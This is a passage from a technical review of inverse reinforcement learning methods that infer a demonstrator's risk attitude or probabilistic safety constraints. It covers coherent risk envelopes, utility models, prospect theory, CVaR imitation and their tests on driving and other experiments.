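The cut is only an upper bound, and quite different people satisfy it. CVaR at level 0.25 has exactly the envelope from 0 to 0.4, because it lets each outcome's probability rise to as much as four times its true value. A risk-neutral driver who wrongly believes that the leader brakes 40% of the time also keeps 2.6, but her envelope is the single point 0.4.

A risk-neutral driver who knows the odds but multiplies the cost of braking by six does the same. She weights cruising by 0.9 and braking by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, which is the same 3:2 ratio as 0.6 to 0.4. On the ledge, CVaR at 0.25 would have matched a fourfold penalty. The multiplier is larger here because CVaR also reduces the weight on cruising, which now has a cost of its own.

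If a rule-following driver was told by her instructor never to leave a gap of less than 2.6, and she is otherwise risk-neutral, she keeps exactly 2.6, because her expected cost rises as the gap grows beyond 1.4. Even a learner who knew about the rule and entered it as a limit on u would get the same bound of 0.4 from the program, and the driver's true value of 0.1 satisfies that bound.

So the bound is correct for all of these drivers. But the learner's predictions of what a driver will do next can be wrong, because the method uses the whole remaining interval as her envelope. This amounts to assuming that she allows for a 40% chance of braking, whether or not she does.

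### Pruning the set of distributions

The full algorithm starts with every possible distribution, solves one linear program per demonstration, and removes the distributions that each solution rules out. Each new program searches only the remaining distributions, which makes later cuts tighter. If the demonstrator acts optimally under a coherent measure and the learner has her costs right, the remaining set always contains her true envelope.

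Singh and colleagues tried this on a simulated system with ten state variables, five controls and three possible disturbances. The errors in predicted actions had dropped sharply after about 10 demonstrations, and the remaining set was close to the true envelope after about 20. The simulated demonstrator made no mistakes, and the learner knew the demonstrator's cost function.

The ledge example shows that the method relies heavily on a control the demonstrator can adjust finely. If a walker takes the ledge, every q in her envelope must satisfy 100q ≤ 10, which is a half-space. If she takes the detour, the learner learns only that at least one q in her envelope is 0.1 or more, which excludes no distribution. A cautious choice between two options therefore doesn't help the algorithm narrow down the envelope, but a driver's choice of a 2.6 gap does, because the driver has also declined 2.7.

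A driver can also be too cautious to be merely planning for the worst. A driver who only considers every possibility would not go beyond 3, so one at 4 must expect the leader to brake. That choice gives the opposite kind of cut, q ≥ 0.75.

The algorithm never restores anything it has ruled out. Majumdar and colleagues point out that if a driver changed from risk-averse to risk-neutral halfway through, the method would still classify her as risk-averse. In the gap example, the opposite error is also possible. If she absent-mindedly drives one stretch at a gap of 1.4, the interval shrinks to between 0 and 0.1, and the learner will predict 1.4 from then on, however many times she returns to 2.6. If she had started at 4, a later gap of 1.4 would leave no distribution that fits both.

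### The convergence theorem

Singh and colleagues state in Theorem 3 that, in the limit of infinitely many optimal demonstrations, the pruned set predicts the demonstrator's actions exactly within a bounded region. The demonstrated states must come arbitrarily close to every state in that region. Under each disturbance, the cost must be strictly convex in the control, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, and must vary continuously with the state. A further technical condition guarantees that a best action exists. Then, at every state in the region, the action that is optimal under the limiting set is also optimal under the true envelope.

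The gap example illustrates the core of the proof. After the cut at 0.4, the distribution q = 0.4 is still in the set. Under q = 0.4, every gap has an expected cost of at least 3.84, and only a gap of 2.6 reaches that minimum. No other distribution left in the set gives 2.6 a higher expected cost. So 2.6 is the best gap for the whole remaining set, and the learner reproduces the observation. Strict convexity makes the best action unique, and continuity extends the match to nearby states.

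The theorem guarantees the right actions, but not the right envelope. The intervals from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.1 to 0.4, and the single point 0.4, all produce a gap of 2.6. They also produce the same gap as each other in any other state where braking is the worse outcome, because only the top of the interval matters there. The learner can infer the bottom only from states where cruising is worse. Suppose a leader that cruises on will take both cars through a toll gate that costs 16, whatever the gap between them. The three envelopes then produce gaps of 1, 1.4 and 2.6, respectively. If the demonstrations included nothing like the toll gate, the theorem doesn't establish which of these gaps is right.

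Strict convexity also fits dangerous situations poorly. A cost that jumps when two cars touch isn't convex, and neither is the choice between passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Singh and colleagues leave the non-convex case open, though the pruned set still contains the true envelope there. The guarantee also assumes a known cost function, one decision at a time and a demonstrator who makes no mistakes, and none of these held in their experiment with people.

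### When the costs are unknown as well

Usually the learner doesn't know how much the demonstrator minds a short gap or a sharp brake, so Singh and colleagues write the cost as a weighted sum of features, c(1)φ₁ + … + c(H)φ_H, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. Fixing the sum loses no generality, because a coherent risk measure ranks options the same way when all costs are multiplied by the same positive number.

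The unknown probabilities now multiply the unknown weights, so the program is no longer linear. Replacing each product of a probability v(j) and a weight c(h) with a new variable, z_jh, makes it linear again. Each demonstration still gives a half-space, and the learner can predict actions from the pruned set of products without separating the two factors.

Separating the probabilities from the weights is harder. If the table of products came from one list of probabilities and one list of weights, each row adds up to a probability and each column to a weight. Such a table has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of each other. This condition isn't convex, so the linear program can't enforce it and also admits tables that no driver could have produced.

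In the gap example, cruising and braking can each have a feature, (u − 1)² and (u − 5)², with unknown weights. A gap of 2.6 implies that the products of probability and weight for cruising and braking are in the ratio three to two. One table that fits has 0.6 and 0.4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its row sums give a braking probability of 0.4 and its column sums a braking weight of 0.4, but a driver with those values would keep a gap of about 2.23, not 2.6. The sums don't recover the driver's probabilities and weights because the table has rank two, while a table of probabilities times weights has rank one.

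To check a recovered answer, Singh and colleagues suggest testing whether the corners of the pruned set are close to rank one and whether the weights read off from different corners agree. In their simulation with three features and 200 demonstrations, the weights clustered tightly around the true ones. However, the rank test can't distinguish a driver with q = 0.4 and equal weights from one with q = 0.1 and a sixfold weight on braking, because both have tables of rank one. Each feature in the gap example occurs under only one outcome, so the driver's choices there can't separate the feature's weight from the probability of that outcome. In the simulation, the random features added to the cost under every disturbance, so the learner could compare their effects across disturbances.

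### Planning several moves ahead

Drivers make a series of decisions, so Majumdar and colleagues divide driving into cycles, with the leader drawing a new manoeuvre at regular intervals. Before each draw, the follower prepares by moving to a position from which she can cope with any manoeuvre the leader might draw. After the draw, she reacts.

This division helps in estimating the unknown costs. Once the leader has committed to a manoeuvre, nothing is uncertain until the next draw, so the demonstrator's reactions reflect her costs and not her risk attitude. Majumdar and colleagues first estimate the cost weights from these reactions with ordinary IRL, then work out how she would have reacted to the manoeuvres that didn't happen, and finally use her preparations to cut the envelope.

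The 2017 version models only one draw ahead. With two or more draws, the reactions that the learner never saw include plans for later draws, which makes the exact approach intractable. Singh and colleagues therefore switch to maximum likelihood. They fix the directions of the envelope's faces beforehand and estimate from the data how far in each face lies. They also allow for mistakes by making the probability of each of the follower's manoeuvres proportional to exp(−β × its risk), where a larger β means fewer mistakes.

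In this version, a risk measure applies at every draw to the cost of the next stage plus the risk of everything after it, so the distortions multiply across draws. If a driver's envelope allows a braking probability of up to 0.4 and she looks two draws ahead, she will plan as if two brakings in a row had probability 0.16 instead of the true 0.01. The risk aversion per draw inferred from her behaviour therefore depends on how far ahead the modeller assumes she looks.

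After the switch, the fitted envelope is no longer guaranteed to contain the true one, and Theorem 3 no longer applies. The likelihood is also neither convex nor smooth. The only evidence for the multi-step version is how well it predicts people's behavior.

### The driving game

Both papers report a game with ten participants, each following an erratic leader. In the first, participants used a joystick, and every two seconds the leader chose among five speed settings. The most common, with probability 0.65, was to carry on as normal, and slowing down had a probability of only 0.025. The method of Majumdar and colleagues predicted the following distance better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten. Participant 1, who dropped back before every draw and closed up again afterwards, had an average error of 6.7 under the risk-sensitive model and 9.1 under the risk-neutral one. For participant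 9 the errors were 11.6 and 5.6. His or her data had cut away almost nothing, so the envelope was close to the full set of distributions, and the authors suspect that one minute of training data was too little. (Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose disturbances that are likely to expose the missing boundaries.)

The second game used a commercial driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Every 1.5 seconds the leader did nothing, accelerated, braked or changed lanes, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Singh and colleagues fitted each participant's weights and envelope to one minute of driving and then predicted 51 further segments of 1.5 seconds. They assumed that participants considered the leader's next two manoeuvres and chose from 15 typical control sequences for the first stage and 5 for the second.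 The envelope had eight faces, an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each manoeuvre. For comparison they fitted a risk-neutral model that used the true probabilities. The figures below are the average percentage by which the risk-sensitive model reduced the prediction error.

| Participant | Distance to leader | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
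| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 |

The average gains over all ten are 10.6% for distance and 11.4% for speed (author's arithmetic). These gains are on driving that was not used to fit the model. A better fit to the training minute would have been weak evidence, because the risk-sensitive model includes a risk-neutral driver as a special case.

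The risk-sensitive and risk-neutral models did about equally well for participant 4, who stayed about three car-lengths behind the leader. The risk-sensitive model's gains were largest for participant 2, who stayed about six car-lengths behind. The fitted envelope for participant 2 put the probability of braking between roughly 0.5 and 0.85, while the true probability was 0.3. The risk-sensitive model did noticeably worse than the risk-neutral one in four places, all with the cars five or six lengths apart. In a stretch where the cars were less than four lengths apart, it gave a probability of about 0.89 to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral model favoured trajectories that would have narrowed the gap further.

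Participant 5 is harder to interpret. This driver also braked early and often, but the envelope gives very low probabilities to the leader braking and a wide range of probabilities to the leader accelerating. Singh and colleagues attribute the early braking to uncertainty about acceleration. That may be right, but it is an odd reason to keep clear of a car in front, and it suggests that an envelope can fit a driver's behavior well without describing the driver's thinking.

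### What else the envelopes may contain

Participant 2's range excludes the true probability of 0.3, which risk aversion alone can't explain. A bet that loses 1 unless the leader brakes has an average loss of 0.7. Under this envelope, the chance of losing is at most 0.5, so participant 2 would assign the bet a loss of no more than 0.5. A risk-averse person who knew the odds would never assign a bet a loss smaller than its average. CVaR can't produce such an envelope either, because its envelope always includes the true distribution.

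The method in *Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions* (Li, 2016) can require law invariance, which means that two costs with the same distribution must carry the same risk. This condition would have excluded Participant 2's envelope. Braking and accelerating both had probability 0.3, so a cost of 1 on either has the same distribution, and the highest probability in the envelope would have to be the same for both. Participant 2's was 0.85 for braking and very low for accelerating. But law invariance makes sense only for people who know the distribution, and the participants in the driving game didn't. When many answers fit the data, Li's method also stays as close to a reference risk function as the observed decisions allow, whereas pruning keeps every distribution consistent with the data.

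The experimenters described the leader's manoeuvres to the participants but withheld the probabilities, so the setting involves ambiguity as well as risk, as Singh and colleagues accept. Participants may also simply have known too little about the leader's behaviour. In the joystick game, a minute contained thirty draws, and about 47% of minutes would include no slowdown (0.975³⁰, the author's arithmetic). Majumdar and colleagues suggest that participant 1 may have misjudged how much the leader slowed down, having seen it so rarely. Neither paper tests a natural alternative, a model that minimises expected cost under a single distribution fitted to each participant, so the gains don't show that anyone's behaviour required a risk envelope with more than one distribution.

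The instructions could also have made participants cautious. In the joystick game, the experimenters gave participants a score for staying close and warned of "significant penalties" for passing the leader, without saying how large. Participants had to guess the size, and anyone who imagined a huge penalty would hang back even without being risk-averse. In the simulator, the experimenters told participants to avoid any collision. A participant who took this prohibition literally would stay far enough back that no manoeuvre by the leader could cause a crash. Neither study compares its model with one that includes a constraint.

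Singh and colleagues argue that changing the cost weights can't replace the risk measure. They call the two models' weights for participant 2 extremely similar, although the predictions differ a good deal. But the weight on getting too close, the only one that concerns danger, is 0.0918 in the risk-sensitive fit, about twice the 0.0466 in the risk-neutral one. Their argument does show that the risk-neutral model couldn't match participant 2 by reweighting the features it had. However, none of those features can express a driver's habit of staying 20 metres back. The closeness feature applies only below 2.5 metres, when the cars are nearly touching, and every other feature that depends on distance penalizes a longer gap. The model can fit such a driver only by lowering her weights on distance or by raising the probability she assigns to the leader braking.

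Stating the probabilities would remove at least one of these explanations. In *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) ask people to choose between pairs of options, such as two portfolios, with the probabilities of the losses stated. They object that earlier methods, including that of Majumdar and colleagues, assume that people always choose what they prefer. In their own method, each answer changes the relative probability of two candidate risk attitudes by a limited factor, so later answers can outweigh a careless one. They prove that the probability of the right candidate approaches one exponentially fast, provided that it is on the list of candidates and the person picks her preferred option with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin. The list has to be finite because some attitudes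 give the same ranking of all the available options, and no number of answers could distinguish them.

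## What other models of risk attitude can be fitted to demonstrations?

A coherent risk measure is translation invariant, so €1,000 already in the demonstrator's pocket adds the same amount to every option and can't change her choice. Yet many people gamble more freely once they have money in hand. Other models of risk attitude can express this habit, though they rule out habits that coherent measures allow. (The sums on invented examples are again the author's own arithmetic.)

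### Expected utility of the total reward

Lazzati and Metelli's utility model, discussed earlier for environments without chance, applies the standard economic account of risk to decision processes. The demonstrator maximises E[U(G)], the expected utility of an episode's total reward G. A concave U makes her risk-averse, a convex U makes her risk-seeking, and a linear U makes her risk-neutral. The learner knows the rewards and has to infer U.

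In their example, a person can take €50 for certain or take a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, and to gamble if they already have €1,000. A square-root utility function produces both choices if the chance of winning is one half. With nothing in hand, the sure option has a utility of √50 = 7.07 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √150 = 6.12. With €1,000 in hand, the sure option has a utility of √1,050 = 32.40 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × (√1,000 + √1,150) = 32.77.

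The person faces the same two options both times, so a policy that depends only on the present state can't describe her. An ordinary IRL method would treat her choices as random. Ignoring the past can cause a large loss. Lazzati and Metelli construct a four-step problem, with utilities from 0 to 4, in which the best policy that ignores earlier rewards falls 0.5 short of the optimum.

A planner can compute the optimal policy by adding the running total of rewards to the state and giving no reward until the end, when the reward is U(total). The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the algorithms round each reward to a grid.

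### Which utilities fit?

The feasible set is the set of all utility functions that make the demonstrator's policy optimal. On the ledge, the worst total is −100 and the best is 0. We can assign these totals utilities of 0 and 100, which only sets the scale. The ledge then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 100 = 95, so we can infer only that a walker who takes the detour assigns its total of −10 a utility of at least 95. A risk-neutral walker would assign it 90.

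CATY-UL, one of the paper's two algorithms, tests a candidate utility. It estimates how far the expected utility of the totals in the demonstrations falls short of the highest expected utility any policy could achieve. This shortfall is what the demonstrator would be giving up if the candidate were her actual utility. The algorithm accepts the candidate if the shortfall, added up over all the environments in the data, is at most a chosen threshold. On the ledge, the straight-line utility has a shortfall of 95 − 90 = 5, and a utility that assigns −10 a value of 97 has none. The number of demonstrations needed grows as 1/ε² for one candidate and as 1/ε⁴ for a whole class of them, where ε is the margin of error around the threshold.

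The other algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a single utility that fits. It repeats four steps and averages the results.

1. Find the best policy under the current utility and simulate it.
2. Compare how often each total occurs under that policy and in the demonstrations.
3. Raise the utility of totals that the demonstrator reaches more often than the policy does, and lower the utility of totals that she reaches less often.
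4. Replace the result with the nearest increasing function whose slope stays within a fixed limit.

In the ledge example, the algorithm starts with a straight-line utility function, under which the best policy crosses the ledge. The demonstrator always goes round and ends at −10, so the algorithm raises the utility of −10. Once that utility passes 95, the best policy also goes round and the updates stop.

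A utility in the feasible set can also fit a walker who obeys a prohibition, but it describes her badly. She goes round even when the chance of a fall is only 0.001, so any utility that fits her choices must give −10 a value of at least 99.9, almost as much as a free crossing. A learner that fits only utilities would infer that she hardly minds a cost of 10.

### Fifteen people in a climbing game

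Lazzati and Metelli tested the model on fifteen members of their lab, who described how they would play a five-move game with four levels. Players start on the second-lowest level. On each move they can stay, climb or cash in. Staying pays €0, €30, €100 or €500, depending on the level. Trying to climb pays nothing and succeeds one time in three. Cashing in pays twice as much as staying, but on every level except the lowest the player drops a level one time in five. Participants knew all the odds and chose a move in 33 situations, each specifying the level, the move number and the money earned so far.

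Ten of the fifteen participants chose different moves at the same level and move number depending on how much they had earned. This is good evidence against models in which past earnings don't matter, but other explanations are possible. Someone determined to finish with at least €100 would also play differently with €60 than with €130, but she would be following a limit on the total rather than a smooth utility function. Some participants may also have been inconsistent over 33 similar questions.

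The paper then compares four utility functions by the percentage of the best attainable expected utility that each participant's policy gives up. The average loss was 13% for a square-root utility, 28% for a linear one and 45% for a quadratic one. It was 22% for participants' own utilities, which were measured by asking what chance of €5,000 they would find as good as various sure amounts.

Lazzati and Metelli read the first two averages as evidence that a risk-averse utility describes people better than risk neutrality. However, measuring shortfalls as percentages automatically favours concave utilities. Suppose a player could get a fixed amount for sure but always takes 72% of it. This is a mistake under every increasing utility, yet the shortfall is 15% with a square-root utility, 28% with a linear one and 48% with a squared one. These shortfalls are close to the reported averages, so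 the averages are weak evidence of whether the participants were averse to risk.

For twelve of the fifteen participants, their own utilities also did worse than the square root. The paper suggests that people can't apply their answers about single gambles to a game of several moves, and that the square root may happen to suit this game. For participants 4 and 11, all four utilities had shortfalls of 1% or less, so their play could have come from either a risk-averse or a risk-seeking person.

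### Gains and losses

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments on choice, separates gains from losses. People compare each outcome with a reference point and weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, fit a demonstrator of this kind. With the reference point at zero, an outcome y has the value

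v(y) = k₊ y^ζ₊ for gains, and v(y) = −k₋ (−y)^ζ₋ for losses.

The ratio k₋/k₊ measures loss aversion, and the exponents set how the curve bends for gains and for losses. In most experiments on single decisions, both estimated exponents are below 1, meaning that people are cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses.

The model applies v to surprises, meaning the difference between what happens and what the option was worth beforehand. The worth z of an option with uncertain reward Y is the number at which the surprises balance, E[v(Y − z)] = 0. If both exponents equal 1 and the ledge is worth −10, a safe crossing is a pleasant surprise of 10 with probability 0.95, and a fall is an unpleasant one of 90 with probability 0.05. These balance when losses count 9.5/4.5 ≈ 2.11 times as much as gains, so a walker with a higher ratio goes round.

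The learner finds the parameters by gradient descent. For each guess at the parameters, it computes the value of every action in every state, then solves a second set of equations for how those values change with each parameter. It assumes the demonstrator mostly picks actions with high values, and adjusts the parameters to make the recorded actions more likely. When an exponent is below 1, the curve is infinitely steep at the reference point, which makes the calculation unstable, so Ratliff and Mazumdar also use a version with a finite slope there. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so they run it from several random guesses and keep the best result.

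They tested it on simulated agents crossing a grid, where each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.93. With 1,000 trajectories and the right kind of value function, the fitted policy's action probabilities were close to the agent's, with an average total variation distance of at most 0.047. (This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions.) They then gave the learner 10,000 trajectories from one prospect-theory agent. The average distance was 0.015 when it fitted a prospect-theory function and 0.054 when it fitted an exponential one, which can't curve in different directions for gains and losses. The exponential model still reproduced the agent's most likely path, so a match between paths is weak evidence for a model of risk attitude.

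In the other test, a passenger can accept a ride at the current price or wait. Ratliff and Mazumdar estimated the price changes and travel times from Washington, D.C. data but simulated the passengers. The fitted policies were again close to the true ones, with average distances of 0.006 to 0.013 for prospect-theory passengers. Passengers who were more loss-averse were more likely to take the ride. The paper is inconsistent about risk aversion, which makes a ride more likely according to the text but less likely according to a caption.

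A model that measures surprises from z cannot explain a pattern that prospect theory was meant to explain, that people are usually cautious about gains but gamble over losses. Suppose someone prefers a sure €50 to a coin flip for €100 or nothing, but prefers a coin flip between losing €100 and losing nothing to a sure loss of €50. The second pair of options is the first pair with €100 subtracted from every outcome. In the model, this lowers both values of z by exactly €100, so the model predicts the same choice both times. A coherent measure has the same problem. An expected-utility model can represent both choices if U is convex over losses and concave over gains.

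### Uncertain rewards under a fixed risk attitude

Some recent work assumes the risk attitude and infers other things. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward for each action in each state as random, and recover its whole distribution from demonstrations. Ordinary IRL recovers a single number, and usually asks only that the demonstrator do at least as well on average as the learner's policy. Wu and colleagues ask for first-order stochastic dominance, which means that for every threshold, the demonstrator's return is at least as likely to exceed it as the learner's. They adjust the reward distributions to reduce

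∫ max(0, F_E(z) − F_π(z)) dz,

where F_E(z) and F_π(z) are the probabilities that the demonstrator's return and the learner's return are at most z.

The researcher chooses beforehand which risk measure the learner's policy maximises, and most experiments use CVaR at level α = 0.05. The inferred rewards depend on this choice, because the same caution can come from strong aversion to a mildly variable reward or weak aversion to a very variable one. Suppose an animal treats a feeding port with a normally distributed reward of mean 1 as if it were worth 0.5. At α = 0.05, the average of the worst 5% of outcomes is 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, so a learner that knows the mean infers a standard deviation of 0.24. At α = 0.5, the average of the worst half is 0.80 standard deviations below the mean, so the learner infers 0.63.

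In a small grid with one reliable goal and one variable goal, a risk-averse agent chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The method located both goals and detected that one had a variable reward, while a Bayesian method that matched only average returns did not detect the variability. Wu and colleagues also applied the method to 159 recordings of mice exploring an arena. The average rewards it inferred correlated at about 0.3 with the mice's measured dopamine levels, and the shape of its distributions matched dopamine better than the shape of those from the Bayesian method.

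In three simulated robot tasks, moving too fast or tilting too far brought a large penalty one time in ten. The demonstrators were trained agents that maximised CVaR, and the learner received ten trajectories. The table gives average scores over five runs. For comparison, it includes behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions directly.

| Task | Distributional IRL | Behaviour cloning | Demonstrator |
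|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,469 | 2,828 | 3,540 |
| Hopper | 886 | 346 | 892 |
| Walker2d | 1,526 | 1,321 | 1,478 |

These results are strong, but the learner had an advantage because it assumed the same kind of risk measure that the demonstrators used. Wu and colleagues report that other risk measures also work as long as they aren't too far from the demonstrator's attitude, and they leave learning the risk measure from demonstrations to future work.

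### Copying low tail costs

An imitator may not need to know the demonstrator's attitude if it can reproduce her results, including how bad her worst runs are. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define the imitator's task as

minimise E[C] subject to CVaR_α(C) ≤ CVaR_α(C_E),

where C and C_E are the total costs of the imitator and the demonstrator. The imitator doesn't know the cost function. The algorithm therefore alternates between finding a cost function that makes the imitator look as bad as possible next to the demonstrator, and improving the imitator against that function. "Bad" here means a high average cost plus λ times a high CVaR.

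Ordinary adversarial imitation compares only how often the imitator and the demonstrator visit each state and take each action. Lacotte and colleagues prove that this can leave a large difference in the tail. If these frequencies differ by δ in Wasserstein distance, the CVaRs can differ by δ/α or more. At α = 0.05, that is twenty times δ. In the ledge example, an imitator that takes the ledge on 2% of journeys and goes round on the rest has an average cost of 9.9, slightly better than the demonstrator's 10. But it falls on one journey in a thousand, and its average cost over the worst 1% of journeys is 19, compared with 10 for the demonstrator.

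An earlier method, risk-averse imitation learning, also penalised the imitator's tail losses. Lacotte and colleagues point out that it compares these with the demonstrator's average loss, so it ignores how much risk the demonstrator takes. They also failed to reproduce the poor tail results that the earlier work reported for ordinary imitation, which didn't surprise them because the simulated robots in those tests moved deterministically. They added noise to the rewards in their own tests.

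An imitator can match the tail of a demonstrator's costs without knowing her motive. Every walker who always goes round at the original fork has an average cost of 10 and a CVaR of 10, so the imitator's target is the same whatever her motive. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) extends matching to the whole distribution of returns. That would copy her results more closely, but here the distribution is also the same for every motive.

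### What expected utility rules out

The best-known objection to expected utility is Matthew Rabin's 2000 calibration theorem. Suppose a demonstrator with concave utility is modestly cautious and would refuse a coin flip that wins 110 or loses 100, whatever her total.

Her refusal means that gaining 110 would add no more utility than losing 100 would take away. Each unit of money gained is therefore worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as each unit lost. Because U flattens as her total rises, its slope at 110 above her present total is at most 10/11 of its slope at 100 below. The same holds at every total, so the slope shrinks by at least one eleventh for every 210 she gains.

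A slope that shrinks this fast limits what any gain can be worth. The sum 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) is 2,310, so no gain, however large, adds more than 2,310 times the present slope. In the other direction, the slope rises by at least 10% for every 210 she loses. A loss of 1,680, which is eight such steps, takes away at least 2,401 times the present slope. She must therefore refuse a coin flip that loses 1,680 and wins a billion, which hardly anyone would do. (Rabin's own bounds are tighter.)

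The theorem applies only if her caution persists at every total. It doesn't apply to a demonstrator with square-root utility, who becomes less cautious as her total grows, refusing the coin flip at 500 but accepting it at 1,000. In Lazzati and Metelli's model, the total covers only the current episode, so the objection matters most for long episodes in which the demonstrator keeps refusing small gambles as her earnings grow.

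CVaR can represent the same refusal without the absurd consequence. At α = 0.9, it averages the worst 90 of a hundred flips, which are 50 losses and 40 wins. The average is (−5,000 + 4,400)/90 = −6.67, so she refuses. But she accepts any coin flip where the possible win is more than 1.25 times the possible loss, such as 2,200 against 1,680.

Maurice Allais found choices that no utility function can explain. Many people prefer €1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of €5 million, an 89% chance of €1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of €5 million to an 11% chance of €1 million. With U(0) = 0, the first preference means that 0.11 × U(1 million) exceeds 0.10 × U(5 million), and the second means the opposite.

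Averaging the expected amount with the mean of the worst 1% of cases produces both of these choices, which CVaR alone doesn't do at any level. The worst 1% of the first gamble pays nothing, so the gamble is worth half its expected 1.39 million, or about 0.70 million, against 1 million for the sure option. In the second pair, the 10% chance is worth 0.25 million and the 11% chance 0.055 million. This average is a coherent risk measure and has the same mean-plus-CVaR form that Lacotte and colleagues use.

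Daniel Ellsberg described a similar difficulty for people who don't know the odds. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies that it is less likely, so no single set of probabilities fits. A risk envelope that allows 0 to 60 black balls does fit, because the worst-case chance of winning is zero for black and one third for "red or yellow". The participants in the driving games didn't know the odds either, so a model with only one distribution could miss this kind of caution.

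### What coherent measures rule out

The weakness of coherent measures is that they are positively homogeneous, so scaling every cost by the same factor can't change a choice. Suppose a hiker goes round the ledge. At a low kerb, every cost is a hundred times smaller, so the detour costs 0.1 and a stumble costs 1, again with probability 0.05. Any coherent measure that ranks the detour as better at the ledge must also rank it as better at the kerb, but most people would just step over the kerb.

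A utility function can represent her choices if, for example, a cost z has disutility z + z²/50. The ledge then has an expected disutility of 0.05 × 300 = 15, compared with 12 for the detour, so she goes round. The kerb has an expected disutility of 0.051, compared with 0.1002 for its detour, so she steps over. The distortion riskmetrics of Liu, Liu and Wei, described earlier, are also positively homogeneous, so they can't represent her. Ratliff and Mazumdar's model can if its two exponents differ, but with equal exponents and a reference point of zero, its predicted choices don't depend on the size of the stakes either.

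Convex risk measures can avoid this problem because they replace positive homogeneity and subadditivity with a weaker condition. One example is the entropic risk measure, (1/λ) ln E[exp(λZ)]. At λ = 0.02 it assigns 13.9 to the ledge and 0.05 to the kerb, so the hiker goes round the ledge and steps over the kerb. However, it ranks options exactly as an exponential utility does, so Rabin's argument applies to it in full. Its choices also never depend on the running total, so it can't represent someone who gambles only once she has €1,000.

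A poor choice of model can make a learner perform worse. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) tests this with a simulated robot that moves among pedestrians and learns from a simulated teacher's preferences between actions with uncertain outcomes. The teacher follows either expected utility or a later version of prospect theory. The expected-utility learner did better with the expected-utility teacher, and the prospect-theory learner with the prospect-theory teacher. The result comes from stated preferences, not demonstrations, and it doesn't show which model suits people. The teachers differed only in their attitude to risk, and none had a limit or rule to obey.

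## How is a tolerated violation probability inferred from demonstrations?

A demonstrator can be risk-neutral and still turn down good gambles if she refuses every action whose chance of harm exceeds some limit. A learner then has to find out which outcomes the limit covers and how high it is. McPherson and colleagues propose a method for both, based on the per-step limit described earlier. For every dangerous state x, it requires

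P(next state = x | present state, action) ≤ ψ(x).

She may also face outright bans on particular actions. These need no tolerance, because chance affects where an action leads and not which action she takes. The learner knows her rewards and the transition probabilities. (As before, the sums on invented examples are the author's own arithmetic.)

### How a demonstrator with a limit chooses

To compare candidate constraints, the learner needs the probability of each recorded choice under each candidate. McPherson and colleagues use the maximum causal entropy model, in which the demonstrator usually takes good actions, sometimes takes worse ones and never takes a barred one. Working backwards from the last step, the learner computes

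Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + E[V(x′)],

V(x) = log Σ exp Q(x, a), summing over the permitted actions,

P(a | x) = exp(Q(x, a) − V(x)) for a permitted action, and 0 for a barred one.

Q is the value of taking action a in state x, and V is the value of being in x. V is a softened maximum, which stays close to the largest Q when one action is clearly the best. At the original fork, the ledge has a Q of −5 and the detour −10. Without a constraint, the walker takes the ledge with probability 0.9933 and the detour with probability 0.0067.

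When outcomes are random, the causal model differs from an older maximum entropy model, which weights each whole trajectory by its probability times the exponential of its reward. In the older model, a safe crossing has a weight of 0.95 and a fall has a weight of 0.05 × e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The ledge is then valued at about −0.05 instead of −5, as if the walker could choose not to fall. In the causal model, each choice depends only on what the walker has seen so far, so she compares expected rewards.

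### Scoring a candidate constraint

Adding a constraint makes the demonstrations more likely if it removes attractive options that the demonstrator never took. McPherson and colleagues measure the effect with the ratio

F = exp V₊(x₀) / exp V₀(x₀),

where V₀(x₀) is the value of the starting state under the constraints found so far, and V₊(x₀) is its value once the candidate is added. F is at most 1, and the likelihood of each demonstration rises by a factor of 1/F, so the best candidate has the lowest F. Barring the ledge gives an F of 0.0067, which makes each recorded detour about 149 times as likely. A candidate that would bar any action in the demonstrations drops out at once.

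Solving the decision problem again for every candidate would take a long time. The paper's main theorem avoids this by computing F from the action probabilities P₀ of the current model:

F_t(x) = Σ P₀(a | x) · Φ(x, a) · exp(E[log F_{t+1}(x′)]), summing over actions.

Φ is the indicator described earlier, 1 for an action the candidate permits and 0 for one it bars. After the last step, F is 1 everywhere, so at the last decision F is the probability that the current model gives to the actions still permitted. At earlier decisions, each action's contribution also shrinks according to how much the candidate restricts the states that action leads to. One backward pass produces the current model and the scores of all the candidates, so computation grows at the same rate as in Scobee and Sastry's deterministic method. The learner adds the candidate with the lowest F to its list of constraints, then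 repeats the pass. Adding constraints one at a time can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry bound how much worse the result can be.

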